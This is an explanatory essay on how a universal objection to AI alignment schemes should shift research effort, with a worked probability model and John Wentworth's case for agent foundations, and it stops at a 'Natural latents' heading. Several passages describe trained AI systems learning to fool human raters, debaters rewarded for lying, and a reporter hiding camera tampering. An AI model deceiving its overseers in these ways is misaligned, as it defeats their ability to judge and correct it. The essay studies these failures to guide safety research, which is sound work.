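# How an objection that applies to every alignment scheme should change research priorities

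## What a universal objection is and what it is said to imply

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, and an *alignment scheme* is a proposed method for doing this with an advanced system. Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network on examples and rewards, not by writing its behaviour line by line. The resulting behaviour can differ from what they wanted in ways that are hard to see by looking at the finished network.

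Critics have found faults in every proposed alignment scheme, but most of these faults are particular to one scheme or a few. A *universal objection* applies to every scheme under consideration. The *shared failure point* is the one step or assumption at which every scheme breaks if the objection is correct. Some researchers conclude from such objections that the field should spend less on scheme comparison (research that ranks schemes or improves them by small steps) and more on foundational work (research aimed at the shared failure point). Others accept that the obstacle exists but reject this conclusion, and still others doubt that there is a single obstacle.

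### A simple scheme and its two classes of failure

The researcher John Wentworth begins his 2022 essay *Why Agent Foundations?* with an alignment scheme he calls obvious and stupid. In this scheme, humans label plans, actions or outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI to produce the good ones and avoid the bad ones. The most familiar version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters judge a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe RLHF as a default part of training many current language models.

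Suppose that developers could run this scheme cheaply and at any scale. Wentworth sees two classes of failure that would remain.

One problem is that people sometimes label a bad thing "good", because they judge by what they can see and understand. Training then selects for whatever earns the label, so the system learns to produce things that look good to the labellers, including some that are bad.

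The other problem lies in what the system learns, and it would arise even if every label were correct. Training selects only for behaviour in the situations it contains. Many different internal goals can produce the same well-labelled behaviour there and quite different behaviour elsewhere. Wentworth compares this to human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. Evolution gave people desires that led to descendants in the ancestral environment, but people with those same desires now use condoms.

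Both failures are easy to miss because the system's results look fine at first. Neither is obviously disastrous by itself, since a system that behaves approximately well in situations close to its training may be perfectly usable. According to Wentworth, the trouble becomes serious when a powerful system optimizes hard for a slightly wrong target, because a proxy stops tracking what is wanted when it is optimized hard (Goodhart's law).

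The usual illustration is a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. When they switched to rewarding total weight, it made heavy lumps of steel. (The story is partly a joke. The satirical magazine *Krokodil* ran a cartoon of a manager with one gigantic nail hanging from a crane.) Number and weight are both reasonable measures of the factory's output as long as nobody is trying to maximize them.

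Stronger optimization makes a system more likely to choose a plan that fools the human labellers, even if the labellers' reliability stays the same. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one plan in a thousand fools them, and that such plans look better to them than any honest plan. A system that picks the best-looking of ten plans will pick a deceptive one about one time in a hundred. A system that searches a million plans will find about a thousand deceptive ones and pick one of them.

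This is also why Wentworth thinks the lesson of a deliberately crude scheme applies to better ones. Any scheme that relies on a stand-in for what people want, whether a label, a rule or a goal inside the network, puts that stand-in under the same pressure.

### Four other schemes

Four more schemes serve as examples from here on. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes systems that make only true statements. It distinguishes this from honesty, which requires only that a system state what it believes. An evaluator can judge truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, without considering the system's beliefs. Developers could ask a truthful system whether it was planning to deceive them.

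*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced AI debate. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Each system is trained to win, so it has an incentive to expose the other's errors, including ones the judge would not have found alone.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes relying on many narrow AI services instead of building a single general agent. Language translation is his model case. A translation service might draw on vast knowledge of the world, but its task is to turn one text into another, and doing that well doesn't require plans for the world's future.

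The last example is a trained reporter. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show after each possible action. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed a perfect picture of it. The AI's predictions must somehow reflect the tampering, so the developers train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions about what the AI knows. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the reporter to answer honestly when humans cannot check its answers.

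### Objections to one scheme and objections to all

Debate depends on the claim, which Irving and colleagues state explicitly, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie in the debate game. If the claim is false, the more persuasive liar wins and training rewards lying. This objection is specific to debate and doesn't affect Drexler's translation service or a reporter trained without debates. Experiments can address it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges towards the truth despite their prior beliefs. When several people judged and the experimenters weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker language models acting as judges made no comparable gains in most settings, and debate sometimes made them less accurate. Such results give developers a reason to prefer debate with human judges to debate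 with weak AI judges, and they help developers compare debate with other alignment schemes.

Dung and Mai draw a similar distinction between specific and general failure modes. A failure mode here is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They checked seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes by argument rather than experiment, and call the result exploratory. The most common failure mode was dangerous generalization, in which a system behaves well in training but badly outside it. It applied to six of the seven techniques, including RLHF and debate, and is close to Wentworth's second class of failure. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposal to build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, so it does not depend on how alignment training generalizes.

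An objection that applies to six of seven schemes is a reason to favour the seventh. (Dung and Mai do find Scientist AI promising, though they expect it to be much less capable than conventionally trained systems, which would make companies reluctant to adopt it.) An objection fails to help anyone choose between schemes only when it applies to all of them. Universality is also relative to the list of schemes considered, since one invented next year may escape an objection that applies to every current one.

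### Three kinds of universal objection

Objections that apply to every scheme can do so for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what researchers could do about them.

**Every scheme fails at the same step.** In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares asks what in each of a series of proposals would keep an AI pointed at its intended goal through a "sharp left turn". Soares expects this change to come when the AI's capabilities generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not. Of truthful AI, Soares asks how developers would keep the truthfulness in place. In Soares's view, an AI that reliably pursued any one chosen thing through the change, even something as simple as making diamonds, would be an enormous advance. A reporter trained to interpret the AI's concepts would either fall behind as the AI developed new ones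 or become as capable as the AI, in which case developers would need a way to keep the reporter honest. Soares expects that narrow AI services will either be too weak to matter or include one general enough to raise the whole problem again. Even interpretability, research on what a trained network computes and represents internally, would solve the problem only if its tools still worked on difficult concepts after the change and gave developers enough understanding to redirect the system.

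The case against narrow services is a weaker example of a shared failure point than the other three. Soares describes that proposal as an attempt to avoid the problem, so the objection is that avoiding it this way won't work, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Soares also warns that the essay presents the proposals through imaginary dialogues, which may misrepresent the people who hold them.

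**Every scheme assumes the same missing ability.** Christiano, Cotra and Xu reach a universal objection, or something near one, by a different method. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker tries to describe a plausible situation in which it produces a dishonest reporter. One such situation is enough for the breaker to win the round. The hardest problem involves two reporters that give identical answers throughout training. One translates what the predictor knows into human terms, while the other works out what a human would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when tampering is too subtle for humans to detect, and nobody can supply correct training answers for those cases.

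Christiano and colleagues then consider debate and two other schemes that use AI assistance to extend human understanding. They assume that every other problem with those schemes has a solution and conclude that ELK remains unsolved. The game can end with a strategy that works on paper or with "a test case that defeats all the algorithms we can think of". Such a test case would be a universal objection in the strict sense. In 2021 they did not think they had found one, and they saw many approaches still to try.

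An objection that identifies something several schemes lack is more useful to researchers than one about a step the schemes share, because whoever finds the missing piece can use it in all of them. Wentworth calls a subproblem that blocks many plans in this way a robust bottleneck. Two schemes that fail at the same step may still need different repairs.

A universal objection is a doubt that applies to any plan. LessWrong's *Fully general counterargument* defines its subject as an argument that a person can use to discount any conclusion they dislike. One example is "It might fail in some way nobody has thought of." Dung and Mai report a more careful one, that no safety technique can be arbitrarily reliable because people write safety code and physical devices malfunction. This is true, and it is a good reason for caution. But it is equally true of bridges and hospitals, and it identifies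 no research problem whose solution would remove the doubt. It also applies just as much to the products of foundational work, so it cannot be a reason to prefer that work.

### The argument for moving effort

The outline below gives the core of the argument that Soares and others make, but omits some of their qualifications. F stands for the shared failure point.

1. All alignment schemes under consideration share failure point F.
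2. Therefore F does not help to choose among them.
3. Therefore choosing among them gains little while F stands.
4. Therefore effort should move from scheme comparison to F.

Step 1 is the universal objection, and it needs its own support. Each of the other three steps needs a further premise to follow from the one before it.

Step 2 requires that F be equally bad for every scheme. RLHF and debate show how this can fail. Both depend on a human judge, and both break when the AI is far more capable than the judge. RLHF breaks when people can no longer assess an answer directly. Debate should break only at a higher level of AI capability, because the judge has help, and this is a reason to prefer it. Dung and Mai suspect that debate would still break eventually, just as a gorilla could not judge a debate between humans in any format.

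Step 3 requires that F be very likely to defeat whatever scheme developers pick. Dung and Mai give the arithmetic for a related case, in which developers combine several techniques so that each can catch the others' failures. If ten techniques each fail independently with probability 0.1, they all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten fail in exactly the same conditions, they still all fail with probability 0.1, so the other nine techniques add nothing, and swapping one for another would add nothing either. Real cases fall between these extremes. If there is an even chance that F turns out not to matter, the quality of the chosen scheme matters in half of all outcomes, and a probability model can show how much difference that makes. Comparing schemes may also be useful after somebody removes F, since developers will still have to choose one.

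Step 4 needs the most support. Even if F blocks every scheme, work on F might not succeed, or might not succeed in time. The step also assumes that researchers can study F apart from any particular scheme, and that no other use of their effort is better. Dung and Mai start from the same worry about shared failures but recommend prioritizing techniques that fail in different ways from the leading ones, even if those techniques are individually less reliable. That advice makes sense only if some scheme can avoid F.

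Soares addresses whether the work is worth attempting. The essay describes the problem as normally hard and badly neglected, and predicts "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem too hard to solve. It also calls a solution necessary but not sufficient, and endorses work on a variety of other real problems. So Soares wants the balance of effort to change, with scheme-specific work continuing. Other writers move faster from pessimism to a research programme. *You won't solve alignment without agent foundations* tests one proposal against two arguments for doom, reports general pessimism about every specific training proposal its author had heard, and names agent foundations as the remedy in its title. It describes itself as mostly a dump of intuitions. Doubt about every existing proposal, even if justified, does not by itself show that agent foundations should come next.

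Supporters of three research programmes respond to the argument differently. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals, optimization and abstraction are. Its supporters hope to replace fragile proxies with definitions that still hold under strong optimization. Interpretability researchers study what a trained network computes and represents, so that developers could look for the failure inside a model before it shows in behaviour. Iterative empirical research means testing methods on existing models, finding and fixing failures, and repeating the process with stronger models. Its supporters think this is also the best way to find out whether F exists and what would remove it.

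## A worked model of how a shared failure point changes the value of research

Steps 3 and 4 of the argument for moving effort are the claims that choosing well among schemes gains little while F stands, and that the same effort would gain more if researchers spent it on F. These are claims about amounts, and the small probability model below shows when each is true. The model does not come from any published work, and its numbers are invented.

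### Multiplying two chances

Suppose that developers build an advanced AI system once, using one alignment scheme, and that the result is either success or failure. Let q be the chance that somebody solves the shared problem in time. If nobody does, every scheme fails. If somebody does, scheme i works with chance s_i. The chance that scheme i succeeds is then

q · s_i

The model also assumes that each kind of research changes only one of these numbers. Foundational work raises q. Scheme comparison leads developers to a scheme with a higher s, or raises one scheme's s a little.

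If two schemes have s_A = 0.6 and s_B = 0.5, scheme A is better at every value of q above zero, because q multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. A funder who knows nothing about q can still rank the schemes, but the value of the ranking, q · (0.6 − 0.5), shrinks in proportion to q.

With q = 0.05, A succeeds with probability 0.03 and B with probability 0.025, so developers who learn to use A instead of B gain 0.005. If they stay with B while foundational work raises q from 0.05 to 0.10, their chance of success rises from 0.025 to 0.05, a gain of 0.025, which is five times as much. Raising q by one percentage point would help them as much as switching to A. Foundational work also helps whichever scheme developers use, which is why Wentworth, in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), directs effort at robust bottlenecks rather than any one plan.

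With q = 0.8, by contrast, choosing A over B gains 0.08, and q would have to rise by 0.16, to 0.96, for the same gain. Once q is above about 0.83, even a guaranteed solution to the shared problem would gain less than choosing A over B.

So step 3 is true when q is low and false when q is high, and experts disagree widely about something close to q, namely how hard it is to align powerful AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports little scientific consensus on this question and quotes the AI company Anthropic, which places the difficulty of developing safe advanced AI anywhere from "very easy to impossible".

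Kremer's (1993) *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* uses a well-known economic model with the same structure. It treats production as a series of tasks and multiplies together how well workers do each one, so a mistake in any task can ruin the product. (The O-rings were among thousands of components in the space shuttle *Challenger*, and their failure in the cold destroyed it.) A better worker at one task adds more output when the other workers are good too. Likewise, raising q or s adds more to success when the other is higher. If foundational work raises q to 0.10 and developers also switch to A, success rises from 0.025 to 0.06. This gain of 0.035 is more than the 0.030 total from making each change alone. A funder who expects foundational work to succeed therefore has more reason to compare schemes.

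The gain of 0.005 from choosing A depends on what developers would have done otherwise. If they were going to use A anyway, the comparison gains nothing, and if they would have tossed a coin, it gains 0.0025. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, recommend judging medical research in the same way, by the mistaken decisions a study would prevent. A statistical paper with the same main title, *Value of Information* (2017), formally defines the expected value of perfect information as the expected loss from the best decision on present knowledge, minus the expected loss from decisions made knowing the truth.

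By that definition, learning the value of q is worth nothing to developers who only have to choose between A and B, because A is better at every value. It can be worth a great deal for other decisions, including whether to build the system. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues that a project able to recognize early that it was not on track to align its AI might stop before a catastrophe.

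### Equal proportional gains and unequal costs

The comparison in the example with q = 0.05 was unfair because it was between doubling q and raising s by only a fifth. Increasing either factor by the same proportion raises their product by the same amount. Raising q by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.06, adds 0.005, as does raising s from 0.5 to 0.6. Doubling q to 0.1 or s to 1 adds 0.025.

The main difference between s and q is how much each can still rise. Even if s reaches 1, success stays at 0.05 until q changes. But q can double four times from 0.05, reaching 0.8. If the shared problem were certain to be solved, scheme B would have a 0.5 chance of success.

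A similar ceiling in computing is known as Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions a computer executed were data-management housekeeping, which seemed to have to run sequentially. Even if that share were greatly reduced, it would limit a machine with many processors to five to seven times the speed of a machine with one. Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel processing was "wasted" unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. The usual formula, given in UMSL's university course notes *Moore's Law*, caps the speedup at 1/(1 − P), where P is the share of a program that can run in parallel.

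The comparison with Amdahl's law overstates the value of foundational work because running times add, while the chances in this model multiply. If a program spends nine hours on sequential work and one hour on parallel work, halving the sequential time saves four and a half hours, while halving the parallel time saves thirty minutes. In this model, doubling q has the same effect on success as doubling s, however small q is, and the same is true of any other proportional increase. A low q does leave more room for improvement.

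How much better q looks than s also depends on the unit. At q = 0.05 and s = 0.5, raising q by one percentage point is worth ten times as much as raising s by one. If the unit is a 1% cut in the remaining distance to 1, q is worth nineteen times as much. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) faces the same issue with a different product, the chance that civilization survives this century multiplied by how good the future is if it does. With the first at 80% and the second at 10%, a percentage point of the second is worth eight times as much. But the essay also considers how neglected and how tractable each problem is, and says that if its case for working on the lower factor fails, tractability is the most likely reason.

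None of these units measures what a funder must pay. In a 2014 essay on research prioritization, Owen Cotton-Barratt offers a rough way to estimate it. Let z be all the effort that people have put into a problem so far. One more unit of effort raises the chance of solving it by k/z. The constant k measures tractability and equals p/ln(y/z), where p is the chance of a solution by the time total effort reaches y. In effect, every doubling of total effort up to y is equally likely to bring the solution.

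Suppose someone gives even odds that the shared problem will be solved by the time effort has grown a thousandfold. Then k is 0.5/ln(1000), or about 0.07, and one doubling of effort adds k · ln(2), or about 0.05, to q, the same as the rise from 0.05 to 0.10 in the example. Someone who gives only a 5% chance of success after a thousandfold increase should expect a doubling to add 0.005 to q. With scheme B this gains 0.0025, half as much as choosing A.

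The work needed for a doubling then depends on how much has already been done. If researchers have spent 500 working years on the problem, a doubling takes 500 more, and if they have spent 50,000, it takes another 50,000. So it matters whether Soares is right that the problem is badly neglected.

Cotton-Barratt describes two cases in which tractability falls sharply. The problem may be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or it may be certain to take a very long time, like sending people to other stars. Someone can therefore accept every number in the q·s model and still reject foundational work because they think the shared problem is impossible or can't be solved before the deadline.

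There is little evidence to settle such disputes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Without protection, the last system would be about 57 times as hazardous as the permitted limit, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. Whether it can do so depends on how productive it is, which Gan says nobody knows.

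A solution to the shared problem may also be worth less in the cases where it depends on extra effort. Forethought makes this point about survival, arguing that a world that only just avoids a catastrophe is probably in poor shape in other ways. Similarly, if extra foundational work matters mostly when the solution comes late, developers may have little time to build a good scheme around it. If s were 0.1 in those cases instead of 0.5, raising q by 0.05 would gain only 0.005.

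### Schemes that avoid the shared problem

The model assumes that every scheme fails unless somebody solves the shared problem. Suppose instead that scheme C avoids F but is otherwise poor, and works with chance 0.04. Scheme A works with chance 0.6 if somebody solves the shared problem, but its overall chance is only 0.03, so developers should choose C. Switching from A to C gains 0.01, twice as much as switching from B to A. Searching for exceptions therefore keeps its value when q is low, and it also tests whether the objection is universal.

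Exceptions are more valuable still if developers can use two schemes together, with either one enough to prevent a failure. Suppose that once the shared problem is solved, A and B fail independently of each other. Together they succeed with chance 0.05 · (1 − 0.4 · 0.5), or 0.04, so adding B to A gains 0.01. Adding more schemes that share the problem could never take the total above 0.05. If C fails independently of A, adding it to A takes the total to about 0.069, a gain of nearly 0.039. This arithmetic supports Dung and Mai's advice to favour techniques that fail in different conditions from the leading ones. They caution that some techniques may not combine. RLHF combines easily with methods that intervene on a network's internal representations, but Scientist AI would need a new design and new training methods, and nobody knows yet whether it is compatible with the usual ones.

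*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) points to another possible exception. It proves that, under certain conditions, catastrophic outcomes are possible for a wide class of tests of AI alignment. It suggests designs that do not maximize a score, such as quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from the better-scoring plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the earlier example, where the thousand best-looking of a million plans are deceptive, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10,000 would take a deceptive one about one time in ten. It would also usually miss the best honest plan.

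The proof does not determine q. The probability of a catastrophe depends on how likely training is to produce each possible proxy for what people value, and the paper leaves that open.

### Doubt about the objection

So far the model has treated the universal objection as certainly sound. Let u be the credence, or degree of belief, that it is. If the objection is unsound, F does not stand in the way and the shared factor is 1 instead of q. On average the shared factor is then

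u · q + (1 − u)

With u = 0.7 and q = 0.05, this comes to 0.335, almost seven times q. Choosing scheme A over scheme B now gains 0.0335. Raising q from 0.05 to 0.10 with scheme B gains 0.0175, because a higher q helps only if the objection is sound.

| Credence u that the objection is sound | Gain from choosing A over B | Gain from raising q from 0.05 to 0.10 with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 |
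| 0.9 | 0.0145 | 0.0225 |
| about 0.83 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| 0.7 | 0.0335 | 0.0175 |
| 0.5 | 0.0525 | 0.0125 |

A person can therefore think the objection is probably right and still have good reason to compare schemes. The two gains are equal at a credence of about 0.83, but this threshold depends on how much foundational work can achieve. If the same effort raised q to 0.30, the threshold would fall to about 0.45. If it raised q only to 0.06, the gains would be equal only for someone certain of the objection.

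Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use the same calculation for estimates of catastrophic risk in *Probing the Improbable*. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. They note that this correction matters most when the original estimate is extreme. A q of 0.05 is extreme enough for the correction to matter, because at u = 0.7 about nine-tenths of the shared factor comes from the possibility that the objection is wrong.

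The same numbers give the value of learning whether the objection is sound. Suppose a funder with u = 0.7 can pay for either the comparison or the foundational work that raises q, but not both. With present knowledge, the comparison is the better choice, with an average gain of 0.0335. If the funder first learned whether the objection was sound, they would pay for foundational work if it was (a gain of 0.025) and for the comparison if it was not (a gain of 0.1). The average gain would then be 0.7 · 0.025 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.0475. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 0.014 to this funder, nearly three times what the choice between A and B is worth when the objection is certainly sound. This is also the most that any study of the question could be worth to them for this decision.

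### Schemes that need different amounts of the solution

A single q implies that all schemes need the same solution. This is doubtful even for RLHF and debate, since debate should keep working at higher levels of AI capability. Suppose A needs a complete solution to the shared problem, which has a chance of 0.05, while B needs only a partial solution, which has a chance of 0.08. Then B succeeds with chance 0.04 and A with 0.03, so the ranking reverses. B overtakes A whenever the chance of a partial solution is above 0.06. When q is low, a small difference in how much each scheme needs can outweigh a large difference in how well the schemes would work once they had the solutions they need.

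Comparing schemes now also means finding out how heavily each one depends on F. The seven failure modes that Dung and Mai list are a start. They find five of them in RLHF but only two in representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity inside a network for concepts such as honesty and adjusts them. Both techniques are subject to dangerous generalization, but the table records only whether a technique has a failure mode, not whether one technique would survive a somewhat worse case of it than the other. The ranking could depend on that difference.

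### What work on schemes can teach about the shared problem

The last assumption to relax is that comparing schemes teaches researchers nothing about q. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies a solver who tries one approach after another without knowing which of them are valid or how hard the problem is. A failure may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. Because all the approaches share the same difficulty, a failure with one should change the solver's beliefs about every other.

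Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard and that half of all approaches are valid. A year of work on a valid approach has a 0.8 chance of success if the problem is easy and a 0.2 chance if it is hard. Before any work begins, each approach has a 0.25 chance of succeeding within a year. If the first one fails, its chance for the following year falls to about 0.11. The chance for an untried approach also falls, to 0.22, because the problem is now more likely to be hard. After five different approaches have each failed for a year, the chance that the problem is hard is about 0.88.

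Wu also finds that the best strategy alternates between new approaches and ones the solver had abandoned. If the solver knew the difficulty from the start, returning to an abandoned approach would never be worthwhile. But repeated failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and if it is, an early approach may have failed only because the solver didn't pursue it for long enough. A run of failed alignment schemes is likewise some evidence of a shared obstacle, but also a reason to look again at schemes researchers dropped early.

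Wu's solver sees only that success has not come, but alignment researchers can often learn why a scheme failed. If debate fails because a weak AI judge cannot follow the arguments, that is little evidence about a reporter trained without debates. If several dissimilar schemes fail in the same way, researchers should raise their estimate of u. Comparing schemes and examining why they fail could therefore provide part of the 0.014 that knowing the truth about the objection was worth, in addition to the gain from choosing a better scheme.

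### The quantities in dispute

People who accept this model can still disagree about where research effort should go, because they can give different values to:

- the credence u that the objection is sound and applies to every scheme
- the chance q that somebody will solve the shared problem in time if research continues as it is
- how much a given amount of extra foundational work would raise q, and how useful a solution would be in the cases where that work made the difference
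- how far apart the available schemes are in s, and how likely a comparison is to change which one developers use
- the chance of finding a scheme that avoids the shared problem, and how well such a scheme would work
- how much the schemes differ in how complete a solution they need
- how much work on particular schemes would reveal about q and u

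## The case for agent foundations

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of agency and abstraction, is a direct attempt to raise q, the chance that somebody solves the shared problem. John Wentworth argues for this work in essays that he updates every year. His way of planning leads him to study abstraction, and he claims that good mathematical definitions can hold up where ordinary proxies fail.

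### Planning around robust bottlenecks

Wentworth describes his preferred route to aligned AI in *The Plan − 2023 Version*. Researchers first sort out their confusion about agency and abstraction well enough for interpretability to work reliably in new situations. They then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and write it into whatever part of the AI searches for plans, a step he calls retargeting the search. But he treats this route as one of many that history might take. He looks for robust bottlenecks, the subproblems that block progress on many routes, rather than trying to make this one happen.

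His example is an engineer in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier, the kind of device that became the transistor. The engineer doesn't know which material or design will work, but some abilities would be useful for almost any design. It would help to build prototypes quickly, including from strange materials, and to see the electric fields, charge densities and conductivity patterns inside them. When a prototype behaved oddly, the engineer would first find out which variables to control to reproduce the result.

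Wentworth also argues that a subproblem that blocks many existing plans is more likely to block the plans nobody has thought of, including the one developers end up following. Work on it should therefore make sense even if events upset every specific plan. But the inference depends on how varied the existing plans are. Twenty variations on one idea will naturally share an obstacle, which is little evidence that a plan built on a different idea would face it.

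Wentworth argues that three quite different lines of work all need a better understanding of abstraction. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail, such as the concept of a tree or the temperature of a gas. He wants to know which summaries a wide variety of minds would learn from the same environment, and how to find those summaries inside a trained network. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that such minds would end up with roughly the same concepts.

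### Three problems that lead to abstraction

The link is most direct for interpretability. To retarget an AI's search, researchers must find the concept they want inside the network. One published technique, ROME, looks for a simple component of the network's weights that seems to correspond to a concept or relation, then edits it. Wentworth objects that this doesn't work reliably because the components turn out to be polysemantic, meaning that one component plays a part in several unrelated concepts. He attributes this to researchers choosing their units (neurons, directions or weight components) because they are easy to measure.

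His slogan for the mistake is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is the set of concepts into which someone divides the world. In his example, an office manager splits a project between a team that piles up rocks and a team that tests widgets, and decides that the teams need to consult each other only about building space. The widget team then proposes to pay someone to take away all the company's rocks. The manager approves without asking the rock team, because the proposal doesn't affect building space. Wentworth thinks a network and its training environment likewise determine the network's natural units, and researchers have to discover them. To check that these units match a human concept, researchers also need an equally precise account of that concept.

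Some people reply that the world is endlessly intricate, so no clean set of units exists. Wentworth used to agree, but he now thinks a bad choice of units makes almost any system look hopelessly complex. Someone who describes a neural network with decision trees will need a huge number of trees and may wrongly blame the network for the complexity. Biology helped change his mind. Mutations can easily connect almost any gene regulator to any other, yet the networks in real cells don't look random, and biologists can understand much of their structure. This is a good reason to search for better units, though it doesn't show that every concept that matters for safety has a clean unit.

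Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. One aim is to develop a test that could find anything in a detailed physics simulation that reliably copies itself, as a bacterium does. No copy will match atom for atom, so the test needs a definition of "a copy of the same thing", and Wentworth estimates that finding one is about 80% of the problem. The field also studies the pointers problem. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that people's values apply to concepts in their own models of the world, not to the state of every particle in the universe. Someone who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, not merely to believe that it is. To give an AI that goal, developers would have to specify what the planter's concept of the tree refers to.

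Wentworth tried a simple version of the obvious approach, looking for a part of the world that fits a mathematical model of an agent. He searched for a basic probabilistic model in equations that describe how *E. coli* bacteria move in response to chemicals. The results were extremely unstable because the equations left the match between model and bacterium badly underspecified. He concluded that people rely on further constraints when they see something as an agent, and that the usual definitions leave these out.

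Metaphilosophy asks how people could do philosophy better. Some researchers, including Wei Dai, see it as the main obstacle to alignment, because people are bad at working out what they want. Suppose a man tells his AI that he loves something, rewards the AI for providing it and fails to notice that it makes him miserable. More feedback will only make things worse. Wentworth estimates that 60–80% of philosophy consists of making intuitive concepts precise, and he regards this as much the same task as understanding abstraction. He imagines an instrument called a pragmascope, which would train a network on some environment and then show which things in that environment almost any learner would pick out.

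The argument from metaphilosophy is the weakest of the three. The 60–80% figure is a guess, and a precise account of what people mean by "good" might not settle what they should want. The three fields also may not share one problem. Interpretability researchers need to find concepts in networks, while embedded agency researchers need to find objects in physics. Wentworth hopes for a single "grand theorem" that would connect the two by showing that certain structures in a trained system match natural abstractions in its environment. Until somebody proves such a theorem, abstraction could turn out to be several separate bottlenecks.

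Wentworth also doesn't expect convergent concepts to be enough for safety. Even if networks learn human-like concepts by default, he gives developers only about a 10% chance of getting an aligned AI by rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear. A network trained this way would learn its raters' predictable mistakes.

### Definitions that survive optimization

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth argues that some mathematical formulations of a concept keep working as intended under heavy optimization. He calls such a formulation a "True Name" and gives an example from information theory. He disagrees with the conclusion many people draw from Goodhart's law, that every definition is an imperfect proxy and will fail if a system optimizes it hard enough.

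Suppose engineers are designing secure equipment and worry that it leaks information by radio. They could ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, but a clever eavesdropper can still recover information from more complicated statistical patterns. If the engineers instead ensure zero mutual information between the two, no analysis of the leaked signal can reveal anything about the internal ones.

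A small case shows the difference. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be Y = X². The covariance of the two, which is zero exactly when their correlation is, comes to

Cov(X, Y) = E[X³] − E[X] · E[X²] = 0

because X and X³ both average zero. By the engineers' first test, the equipment is secure. But an eavesdropper who receives 0 knows that X was 0, and one who receives 1 knows that it was not. Mutual information measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Here X fixes Y completely, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty in Y, which is 0 a third of the time and 1 the rest of the time:

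I(X; Y) = ⅓ · log₂ 3 + ⅔ · log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.918 bits

It takes about 1.585 bits to identify X, so more than half of the secret gets out. With zero mutual information, the probabilities for X would stay the same whatever Y was, and no calculation on Y could change that. (The guarantee covers only the signal that the engineers considered. It offers no protection against a leak through the power cable.)

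A True Name doesn't have to be exact. Suppose that an AI maximizes an objective V that is within ε of the true objective U for every possible plan. Let a be the plan that scores highest on V, and let b be the plan that is truly best. Then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no plan scores higher on V than a. If V is never wrong by more than one point on a hundred-point scale, even perfect optimization of V yields a plan at most two points worse than the best one.

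This argument fails if the limit holds for most plans but not all. An objective could be exactly right about 999 plans in a thousand and still lead to disaster, because an optimizer will choose the remaining plan if the objective overrates it enough. The Soviet factory's tiny nails were an example. Wentworth therefore says that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. Developers can't check an objective against every plan a powerful AI might consider, so they would need some understanding of why the error stays small in cases they have never seen.

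Different failures require True Names for different concepts. To deal with labels that reward the wrong things, Wentworth would like a formulation of human values, or a "pointer" from which somebody could derive one. He might also accept a formulation of a substitute such as "do what I mean" or corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. To deal with a network that has learned the wrong goal, he wants formulations of "optimizer" and "goal" that would let developers inspect the network for goals they did not intend. Researchers who pursue any of these soon find they also need to define world models, counterfactuals and abstraction.

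People sometimes solve such problems without any formal definition. Competitive markets and reputations produced good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of either. Cryptographers could see that the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message, was secure before anyone could prove it. Wentworth accepts that alignment might also be solved without a formal definition. But people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often disastrously, and without a theory it is hard to tell which parts of a working method are essential. A mistake with a powerful AI might look fine while there was still time to correct it.

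Wentworth proposes a demanding test for a True Name. Researchers should be able to start from many different instances of a concept and arrive at the same formulation each time. They should then show, mathematically and by experiment, that whatever fits the formulation also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

### Natural latents

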